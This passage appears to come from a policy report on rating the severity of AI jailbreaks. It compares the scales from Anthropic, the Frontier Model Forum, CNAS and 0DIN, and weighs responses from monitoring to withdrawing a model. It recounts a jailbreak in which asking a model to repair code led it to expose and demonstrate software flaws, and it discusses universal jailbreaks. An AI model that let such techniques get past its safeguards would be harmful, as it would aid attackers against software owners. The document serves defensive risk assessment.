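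The researchers may have found a way to make Fable 5 search for flaws in general but tried it only on easy ones. Fortune (2026) points out that Fable 5 had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other code. The Amazon test seems to have included few or no flaws that Anthropic would class as high-risk to find.

Stamos replies, as he also told Axios, that the technique did not come close to the large-scale, autonomous work that makes Mythos dangerous. The manual steps Moussouris describes also suggest that it would be slow to use on a large scale. These are good reasons to doubt that the technique reached much further, but they are based on what Amazon did, and someone else might take it further.

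A direct test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Testers would apply the Amazon technique to Fable 5 as it was before the repair and see whether the model found any of those flaws. Anthropic has everything it needs to run this test, but its public comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

Anthropic partly accepts the objection in its draft framework. A single output that is severe enough, such as one revealing a new and critical flaw in widely used software, can raise a jailbreak's rating even when the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. By the same reasoning, a single harmless output shouldn't be enough to conclude that a technique is harmless.

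#### The developer chose the comparison

Anthropic picked the models, ran the tests and decided what counted as the same result. It had a strong interest in finding that Fable 5 added nothing, because its most valuable new product was offline. It could have reached that finding without saying anything false, for example by giving the weaker models many more attempts than Fable 5 had needed.

An outright false claim would have been risky for Anthropic, though. Amazon or the government could have rerun the comparison and embarrassed the company, since both had the report and anyone can use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. That risk makes it fairly likely that the listed models can do what Anthropic says at least some of the time, but it is much weaker evidence that they do it as easily as Fable 5.

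David Sacks gave a different reply in his post, which would apply even if Anthropic's comparison were perfect. As quoted by Tsai (2026), he held Anthropic responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small". A company can reasonably have a duty to repair a safeguard that doesn't work as advertised, whatever other models can do. But that duty doesn't settle whether the model has to go offline during the repair, which depends heavily on the size of the capability gain.

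An outside tester could remove most of the doubt about the comparison by choosing the models and the tasks, setting the number of attempts in advance and publishing the success rates without the prompts. CAISI would be an obvious candidate because it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

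## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

During the June dispute, Anthropic called the Amazon technique narrow, while David Sacks argued that it let people operate a cyberweapon. They had no agreed scale for measuring how far apart they were. Software security has had such a scale for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, which gives companies, security teams and regulators a common way to discuss it.

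Several organisations are trying to build an equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, followed with its own scale in November. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so neither can be used to rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A rater finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the points.

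| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different ones |
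| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

The wording on retries comes from Anthropic's shorter outline of June 30, which Resilient Cyber reproduces.

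Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, and ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at using language models. A jailbreak that yields expert exploits but that only a very skilled prompter can operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

Real cases may be harder to sort. Amazon's researchers turned Fable 5's output into test scripts by hand. A rater could lower the score for gain, because the researchers supplied some of the expertise, or the score for ease of weaponisation, because the model did less of the work. Lowering both would count the same limitation twice.

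Anthropic also rates the gain lower if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work. That makes sense when checking an output takes judgment, but less so for an exploit that an attacker can test automatically.

#### Why the points add up

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding points can produce a scale like this if each point stands for a multiplication. Very roughly, the harm from a jailbreak is the extra help it gives with one attack, times the number of kinds of attack it works for, times the number of people who can use it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

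log(help × breadth × users) = log(help) + log(breadth) + log(users)

A rater who scores each factor by its logarithm can therefore just add the scores.

This also helps to explain why the draft stops scoring and rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. Zero help multiplied by any number of users is still zero, but a plain sum would give a useless jailbreak points for being broad, easy and public. Zero has no finite logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule for it. Zeros on the other axes don't need one, because a technique that works on a single vulnerability still works, and a confidential technique can leak.

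Above zero, a high score on one axis can make up for low scores on others. A jailbreak that scores 4 on gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first could give an attacker expert-level help if it became widely known, while the second is mediocre in every respect.

A second rule partly deals with this. The calculated level is a floor, so raters may raise the final level above it but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

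- The jailbreak has produced an output that is severe enough on its own, such as a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed weaknesses.

A developer that accepts the four scores therefore can't argue for a lower total. But it can argue for lower scores before accepting them, and if it successfully argues that the gain is zero, the other scores don't count.

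#### Experts and novices

Anthropic reserves the highest gain scores for jailbreaks that help experts, even though a thousand novices with working ransomware might do more damage than a few experts who work slightly faster. The ease axis doesn't fully correct for this, because it mainly measures how much skill with language models a jailbreak requires.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that novices are already able to buy or download a lot of what they need. If so, the low score comes from what they can already get, not from their lack of skill. A jailbreak that gave novices something they couldn't already get would then deserve a higher score than the draft seems to allow.

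### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 has four scores, each from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (severity) | No better than existing models or tools | The jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
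| Capability scope (severity) | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware |
| Ease of deployment (likelihood) | A very knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery (likelihood) | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

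The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical. The total would range from 0 to 12 if all four scores counted equally, but Tom's Hardware reports that the capability gain acts as "both a floor and a ceiling" for the rest. Presumably this stops publicity from making a nearly useless jailbreak critical, or obscurity from making a very powerful one trivial. That would prevent some of the odd trade-offs in Anthropic's plain sum.

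A jailbreak with a gain of zero may still be harmful, and developers should handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. An attacker can already buy this service on the black market or use a model with weaker safeguards, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than the ones on sale.

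As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline rises when other models improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 for gain in 2026 and 0 in 2028.

The two scales differ most at the top. The Forum gives its top score for gain when a jailbreak brings out everything the model can do, whereas Anthropic gives its top score for expert-level help with severe consequences. If a jailbreak removes all of a model's safeguards, but the model is then only slightly better at hacking than its competitors, the jailbreak could score 3 out of 3 on the Forum's scale but 1 out of 4 on Anthropic's. If the model is no better than its competitors, the same jailbreak fits the Forum's descriptions of both 3 and 0, and 0 is the sensible score because the attacker has gained nothing.

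The hypothetical test in the previous section shows how the Forum's scale would apply to a more capable model. The jailbreak in that test yielded 4 of a possible 54 extra flaws, or about 7%, so its gain score should be near the bottom of the range.

Version 1.0 is still a draft. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. It advises against relying on the framework before then, so a rating from version 1.0 would only weakly support any decision about a model this year.

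### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wants the government to judge each jailbreak on four axes, without points or a formula:

- **Universality** runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields.
- **Depth** runs from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to long autonomous tasks.
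- **Unlocks** covers how dangerous the answers are, from minor or already available abilities to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion** covers how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read a published prompt.

Anthropic and the Forum do not rate depth separately. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows why doing so might be useful. Its depth increased within days, from single exchanges to long tasks, although only one expert team could use it. Anthropic's scale could reflect that progress only under gain or ease of weaponisation, where a rater could easily miss it.

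CNAS also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Someone who reads a general description of a jailbreak still has to write a prompt that works, while anyone can copy a published one. Anthropic's draft gives the full discoverability score once the technique is public.

Because the axes have no points, two officials could agree on where a jailbreak falls on all four and still disagree about whether it is worse than another one. But the axes show officials what to find out, and CNAS published them when officials had no scale at all.

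### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, the security group that counted 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5's first day, uses a formula to rank jailbreak techniques against each other. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *M* is the share of tested models. *R*, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. *F*, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 80%:

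10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

0DIN measures quality with automated tests that look for expected details in the answers. Four of its five standard tests concern drugs or weapons, and the fifth checks how much of the first chapter of a Harry Potter book the model will recite. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes an update with seven scoring modules, which also cover genetic manipulation. The Harry Potter test is good for checking whether a technique gets past a refusal, since a computer can compare the answer with the book. But nobody can hurt anyone with the answer, so a high score on it doesn't necessarily mean the jailbreak is dangerous.

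The formula does not include capability gain. 0DIN's nearest equivalent to a baseline is a rule that a technique must work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN finds that those models break content rules too readily.

The formula also gives low scores to jailbreaks that affect only one model. Suppose a technique defeats the safeguards on Fable 5 on every subject, with perfect answers, but fails on every other model. 0DIN caps the comparison at 5 vendors and 31 models, so the score is 10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.30 + 0.30), or about 6.55. That is lower than the score in the worked example, where the technique failed on a third of the subjects. This is reasonable for a ranking that favours weaknesses many companies share, but it would badly mislead an official who needed to know whether the most capable model on the market had become dangerous.

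#### One technique, many models

0DIN is right that spread matters, and the other scales can miss it if used carelessly. Suppose one technique unlocks five equally capable models on the same day. Each developer compares its own jailbroken model with the other four, finds that they can do the same things, and reports a capability gain of zero. Yet attackers can now do something that no available model would have helped them do the day before.

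To avoid this, raters have to exclude from the baseline anything the same technique unlocks on other models. CNAS wants the government to test each reported jailbreak on models across the industry, which would reveal shared weaknesses.

### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic's Log4Shell example of the moving baseline also shows how the axes combine. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when the company assumes no other tool or model could, and the same jailbreak today, when every scanner finds it.

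In 2021, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would have scored high on capability gain. But its breadth score would have been zero if it found only that flaw, and its discoverability score would also have been zero if a trusted researcher had kept the technique secret. The total might have been fairly low, even though Log4Shell was one of the most serious flaws in years. Anthropic's rule about raising the level is useful here, because the first reason it lists is a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

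Today the gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try. The Forum's gain score would also fall to zero, and on CNAS's unlocks axis the jailbreak would move from the most dangerous end to the least dangerous end. 0DIN's score would stay the same, because its formula doesn't depend on what attackers can already do.

The falling score applies to the jailbreak, not to Log4Shell itself. A company that still runs the unrepaired software is in as much danger as ever, and probably more, since anyone can now look up how to attack it without the jailbreak.

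Log4Shell is an easy example because Anthropic assumes the baseline, meaning what attackers can already do. A rater in a real case has to estimate it, which is hard because attackers may keep their tools secret. In December 2021, nobody could have ruled out that a criminal group or intelligence agency had a tool that could find the flaw.

The example also shows that a rating needs a date, because the gain tends to fall as other models improve, while discoverability rises as the technique spreads. The rule against lowering a level therefore has to apply only within a single assessment. Otherwise, the Log4Shell jailbreak would still have its 2021 rating.

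### The Amazon finding on each scale

The Amazon finding is harder to rate because the capability gain is disputed. The table below shows illustrative ratings under three assumptions about the gain. The ratings on the Forum's scale use a score of 1 for scope, because the technique worked on several flaws but only for finding and demonstrating them. They also use 1 for deployment, because the researchers did several steps by hand, and 2 for discovery, because asking a model to repair code takes no special equipment.

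| Scale | Other models do just as well | Fable 5 does slightly better | Fable 5 does as well as Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CJS-0, and scoring stops | A low gain score, plus the other three axes | A high gain score, plus the other three axes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Gain of 0, so the jailbreak adds nothing that the framework rates | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 out of 12 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 out of 12 |
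| CNAS | Lowest on unlocks | Somewhat higher on unlocks | Near the top on unlocks |
| 0DIN | At most 3.55 | At most 3.55 | At most 3.55 |

On the Forum's scale, raising the gain from 0 to 1 takes a jailbreak from no real rating to almost halfway up the scale, a bigger change than raising it from 1 to 3. The Forum's rule that gain limits the other scores may soften this jump. Even so, the argument over a jailbreak like Amazon's will mostly be about whether the gain is zero or very small, which is the hardest difference to measure.

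0DIN's formula doesn't include the gain, so the score doesn't change. The score is low because the technique affected only one vendor and because *R* is zero, since nobody can get instructions for a nerve agent by asking a model to repair code. The score is 3.55 if fidelity is perfect, but 0DIN has no standard cybersecurity test to check that.

The public evidence suggests that the output Amazon obtained belongs in the first column. Anthropic says that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration, and the outside experts who have spoken about the finding agree that it was minor. The technique itself could still belong in the second column, because Anthropic compared the models only on flaws that were apparently easy to find. The third column would apply only if Fable 5 had done long autonomous work, which Stamos says Amazon never claimed.

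The gain also depends on whether the rater counts other jailbroken models in the baseline. CNAS reports that in April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If attackers could also jailbreak GPT-5.5, the baseline in June included everything that model could do, and the gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 was smaller than a comparison with the restricted GPT-5.5 suggests. But the institute's testers are among the world's best, and a typical criminal might not have been able to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

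Moussouris said in Fable 5's defence that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. This argument could have raised the jailbreak's severity rating, because on Anthropic's draft scale the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level. Anthropic produced a classifier in under three weeks, but it caused more false positives, so whether this reason applied depends on how soon a fix has to arrive to count as quick. The lack of a quick fix should raise the rating only if the jailbreak helps attackers, since one that gives them nothing isn't a threat even if it can't be fixed.

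Even with an agreed scale, the two sides would probably have disagreed in June, but the scale would have narrowed their disagreement to whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 could do the same work about as reliably. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have tested that together in a few days.

### Lessons from CVSS

The main problem with CVSS has been that people treat severity as risk. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw is in theory. It doesn't account for whether criminals are using the flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. Many organisations still used the scores to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research by a scientific society, the Association for Computing Machinery, that found this worked no better than picking flaws at random. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with SSVC, a decision framework that takes more of the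 circumstances into account.

Another system, EPSS, uses more than 1,400 pieces of information about each flaw to estimate the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use the third version of EPSS can get the same protection as they would with CVSS for an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't measure which of an organisation's computers matter most.

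Anthropic's and the Forum's ratings partly account for likelihood by scoring how easy a jailbreak is to use and to discover. But neither scale counts whether anyone is actually using it. A public technique that no criminal has used would score higher than an otherwise identical one that a single hostile intelligence service had found and kept secret. In June, Lutnick said he feared foreign military intelligence, and for that threat the discoverability score could rank the more dangerous jailbreak lower.

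An EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. A statistical forecast needs a large number of past cases, and developers have published very few in which someone used a jailbreak for a real attack. Each developer also sees only its own traffic. In the meantime, a developer could state next to each rating whether it found anyone else using the technique in its logs, though a log review can miss cases.

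#### Where the model runs

The same jailbreak can do much more damage in one system than in another. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says that people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

This matters most when an attacker manipulates an AI system that belongs to someone else. In the June dispute, officials mainly feared that attackers would use Fable 5 from their own accounts to find flaws in other people's software. Where a company has installed the model makes little difference to that threat, so one rating can serve everybody. A company that runs AI agents would still have to adjust the rating to its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't, because most never adjusted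 their CVSS ratings.

#### False precision

A score of 6.95 looks more exact than it is. 0DIN's worked example tests three subjects, so each one is worth a full point. The score would have been 7.95 if the technique had worked on the third subject, or 6.80 if the answers had averaged 75% instead of 80%. The second decimal place depends on choices that have little to do with how dangerous the technique is.

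The weights are also a choice. If all four parts counted equally, the worked example would score 6.92, which is almost the same, but the technique that completely defeats Fable 5 and nothing else would drop from 6.55 to 5.58.

Broad levels such as Anthropic's avoid the decimals but exaggerate small differences near the boundaries. A single point on one axis can put two almost identical jailbreaks in different levels, and on an exponential scale the higher one appears several times as serious.

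#### Disagreement between raters

Raters using these scales have to judge what counts as expert-level output, how much effort is "little" and whether two kinds of attack are unrelated. If one rater scores a jailbreak a point higher than another on each of the Forum's four scores, their totals differ by 4 out of 12. If the Forum divided the range into four equal bands, the two totals would always fall in different bands.

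Raters with opposing interests will probably disagree most about the capability gain, where a single point can matter most. They could reduce the problem by scoring the jailbreak separately before they discuss it, and by publishing all four scores with the final level. Outsiders could then see, for example, that both sides agreed on everything except the gain. If Anthropic published only "CJS-0" and an official only "critical", they would be repeating the June argument.

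### Who writes the scales

Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and the Forum's member companies fund the Forum. Both scales therefore have the backing of the companies whose models would be rated. Resilient Cyber objects that such a scale will have the same credibility problem as a software company that rates its own flaws.

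Some of the rules serve the companies' interests. Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's rating falls whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Confidentiality lowers the discoverability score, which suits companies that already prefer secrecy. The company that made the model is also usually the first to measure the capability gain, on which the rest of the rating depends.

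But each rule has a good reason behind it. An official who ignored the baseline might withdraw a model without making anyone safer. CNAS, which develops no models, put "already-available capabilities" at the bottom of its unlocks axis before Anthropic published the draft. Developers know more than anyone else about how jailbreaks work in practice, so a scale written without them could easily be unusable. Resilient Cyber itself considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation.

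Resilient Cyber would rather have an established security organisation maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that already publishes AIVSS, a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in that choice. Other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, and from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The companies would still help write the rules but would no longer make the final decisions about them.

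Who assigns the scores probably matters more than who wrote the scale. An independent tester could get an honest result with the companies' own scale, while a developer could run a weak test and report a gain of zero even on a neutral one. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models and rate it. That would take the scoring away from the developer, but a government in a dispute with a company isn't neutral either. Anthropic says its list of reasons for raising a level is incomplete, so an official who distrusted the company could use that to rate a modest finding as critical.

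## When a weakness justifies restricting access

Even if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a severity rating for the Amazon technique, they would still have had to choose a response. Taking Fable 5 offline was the most drastic option. CNAS lists several milder ones, most of which developers already use.

### From watching to withdrawal

| Response | What it stops | General cost | Cost to defenders |
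|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for people using the jailbreak | Repeat users, once someone notices them | Staff time and stored customer data | Very low, apart from mistaken suspensions |
| Patch the weakness | The reported technique and close variations | Days or weeks of work | Some new false positives |
| Widen blocking | Many techniques, including some that nobody has reported | Frustrated users | Refusals of ordinary security work |
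| Route risky requests to a weaker model | Help that only the stronger model can give | Worse answers | Worse help with hard problems |
| Verify identity | Anonymous attackers and banned users who return | Privacy and delay | Exclusion of those who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Limit access to vetted users | Nearly everyone else, unless they steal or borrow access | Lost customers | Small teams and volunteers lose the model |
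| Withdraw the model | All use of a hosted model | Everyone loses access | Everyone loses access, including the best defenders |

Monitoring is a light measure, but the first attackers may succeed before anyone notices them. It also has drawbacks for the developer, and Anthropic admits that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". When a developer does notice a suspicious account, it can act against that account alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a family of models released in July, the company may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that these measures are imprecise, because some of the people they catch will be defenders.

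A patch disrupts other users less than wider blocking does, but it works only against techniques the developer knows about. Wider blocking can also catch unknown techniques. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system still flagged only about 81% of the high-risk cyber activity.

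Wide blocking hinders defenders when they most need help, because someone using a model to investigate an attack has to show it the attack. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse an attack after the guardrails on American models got in its way. Attackers can also switch to another model when one blocks them.

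Routing requests to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing them. Fable 5 does this automatically, while OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Routing helps only if the stronger model would have given the attacker more help than the weaker one, which is doubtful for the Amazon technique.

Identity checks make a ban harder to evade, though they can't reveal what someone intends to do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets people verify their identity and apply for more permissive safeguards. They must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models. Limiting a model to vetted organisations is stricter. A bank will probably pass the vetting, but a volunteer who maintains software the bank relies on may not.

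Withdrawing a hosted model stops all misuse of it, but the benefit shrinks as other models match its capabilities. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

How much a withdrawal harms defenders also depends on whether the model is better at defence or attack. OpenAI says current models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets, so broad access does more good than harm for now. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the access, and it warns that the advantage for defenders may narrow. But if it is right, withdrawing a model today takes more away from defenders than from attackers.

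Governments can also respond without restricting access to the model. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak lets more people attack a certain kind of system, the government could help the owners protect those systems. This takes time, but it also protects the systems against attackers who use other models.

### A simple decision rule

To compare two responses, let *r* be the expected harm from the jailbreak per day, above the baseline of what attackers could do anyway. Each response removes a share *m* of that harm and has a daily cost *c*. Its net benefit is therefore *rm* − *c*. If withdrawal has the values *m*₁ and *c*₁, and a milder measure has *m*₂ and *c*₂, withdrawal is better when

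*r*(*m*₁ − *m*₂) > *c*₁ − *c*₂

The left side is the extra harm that withdrawal prevents, and the right side is its extra cost.

As a hypothetical example, suppose withdrawing a model would prevent all the harm from a jailbreak and cost $20 million a day, while a patch would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $1 million a day. Withdrawal would cost $19 million a day more than the patch to prevent the remaining 10%, so it is worthwhile only if the jailbreak would otherwise cause more than $190 million of harm a day. The patch is better than doing nothing if the harm exceeds about $1.1 million a day. Between those two thresholds, the company should patch the model and leave it online.

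The threshold depends heavily on how well the patch works. If the patch removed only half the harm, withdrawal would be better above $38 million a day. If it removed 99%, the threshold would be $1.9 billion a day. People who disagree about withdrawing a model may therefore disagree mainly about how well the patch works.

Any estimate of the harm from withdrawing a model must include the harm to defenders who lose access, or it will be much too low. If a hospital's security team misses a flaw because it can no longer use the model, and a criminal then exploits that flaw, the damage counts as harm from the withdrawal.

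On Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, *r* was close to zero because other models could produce the same output. No withdrawal would be worthwhile at that level. Officials who believed that the jailbreak gave people most of Mythos's abilities would have put *r* far higher. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but under it the decision depends more on *r* than on whether someone has broken a safeguard.

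### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows *r* very well. Experts might estimate the harm from a new jailbreak at anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion a day. With the invented costs above, the company should restrict access if the harm is at the top of that range, but not if it is at the bottom. More testing could narrow the range, but the company has to decide what to do in the meantime.

Rare catastrophes make the problem worse. Suppose a jailbreak creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a day, so the company should patch the model. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is $200 million a day, and the company should withdraw the model. No test can tell those two probabilities apart. Most days would pass without an attack at either probability, so a quiet week would be no evidence that the company had chosen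 correctly.

An average also gives a small chance of ruin the same weight as a steady loss of the same expected size. People buy insurance because they consider the chance of ruin worse, and a government could reasonably be more cautious than the rule implies. But at $20 million a day, an 18-day withdrawal costs $360 million, and a government that withdrew a model over every alarming report would incur that cost repeatedly, mostly for jailbreaks that turned out to be minor.

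The rule compares withdrawal with a patch, which may not exist yet if the repair is slow. Suppose the patch will take 18 days, and until then the company can only monitor closely, which removes 40% of the harm for $2 million a day. Withdrawal would prevent the remaining 60% but cost $18 million a day more than monitoring, so it is better if the harm exceeds $18 million ÷ 0.6, or $30 million a day. A jailbreak that would cause $100 million of harm a day therefore justifies taking the model offline until the patch is ready.

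Wider blocking can change that result if the company can introduce it immediately. If the blocking removed 80% of the harm and cost $5 million a day, the threshold for a temporary withdrawal would rise to $75 million. A company that had prepared the blocking in advance would have a much better answer to an official demanding immediate action.

Officials applying the rule also consider only one incident at a time. Researchers and companies may stop reporting weaknesses if they expect any report to lead to a model being shut down, and the developer would then learn about fewer of them. Officials should therefore count the loss of reports as a disadvantage of withdrawal, even though it's very hard to quantify.

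### Fixing the threshold in advance

A company that waits for a jailbreak before deciding how much risk to accept will have to decide under pressure, with its revenue at stake. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could decide earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's hypothetical developer sets a limit, *T*, on the expected harm from misuse, then estimates how close the model is to it.

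The estimate starts with red-teaming:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get those requests answered. The developer records how long each person takes and grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. When a red-teamer does something that would get an account banned, the developer lets them continue but adds the time that an attacker would need to get a new account.
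4. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how much time an attacker must spend to get a given number of answers.

A second set of estimates concerns the attackers. Experts judge how many people will try each year (*a*), how much damage each success would do (*D*), and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They also judge the chance of success after a given amount of work. If *P* is the average chance of success across all these attackers, the expected harm per year is

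*R* = *a* × *D* × *P*

The harm added by the model is *R* with the model minus *R* without it.

Safeguards slow attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and would ask for four a day. Without safeguards, that takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will give up before then.

Here is an invented example with 100 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success:

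| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | $100 million | None |
| Model with working safeguards | 0.3% | $300 million | $200 million |
| Model after its safeguards collapse | 2% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |

If the developer has set *T* at $500 million of added harm, it can release the model with working safeguards but must act before a jailbreak pushes the risk over that limit. It can also work backwards from *T* to find how quickly a red team would have to jailbreak the model for the risk to reach the limit. That time, in hours, would give the developer a trigger that testers can measure, unlike the dollar figure.

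Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps testing after release, including by searching black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker might. If the risk seems likely to exceed *T*, the developer improves the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

#### How long the developer can wait

The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a release in which attackers began their attempts at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to exceed *T*, because each attacker still needed time to do the work. A developer that restricted access within one month would have acted in time, even if it never found a patch.

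Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks, so it would have met a one-month deadline without taking Fable 5 offline. This doesn't show that the government should have waited, because Clymer and colleagues designed the method for harms that take an attacker weeks or months. They warn that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough to faster ones. Some cyberattacks are much faster, since an attacker who already has access to a network may need only one working exploit.

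The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. A widely shared jailbreak might attract many new attackers, and then the risk would reach *T* sooner.

The attackers in this safety case are novices with less than $30,000, whereas Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence. A state agency can pay skilled people to work on a jailbreak for as long as it takes, so safeguards that make a novice give up may hardly slow it down. A threshold based on novices would therefore not have addressed the government's stated fear.

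#### What a threshold leaves out

*T* limits risk without accounting for the cost of restricting access. In the invented example, the collapse of the safeguards adds $1.9 billion of harm a year, or about $5 million a day. That is well over *T*, so the developer must reduce the risk or restrict access. Yet by the earlier decision rule, a withdrawal costing $20 million a day would do more harm than good. Whoever sets *T* therefore has to consider the cost of restricting the model when choosing the threshold.

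Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can make cautious assumptions, but too many would produce false alarms, which the paper compares to "crying wolf". A less scrupulous developer could choose optimistic assumptions and never reach *T*. Still, if a developer publishes *T* and its assumptions before release, it will find it harder to change the standard afterwards, because everyone can see if it abandons them when a jailbreak appears.

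### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI were less definite than this imaginary developer when they described their 2026 releases.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology, so it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A universal jailbreak might show that the safeguards no longer do this, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The company says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Its account of the jailbreak testing doesn't name a result that would lead OpenAI to withdraw a model.

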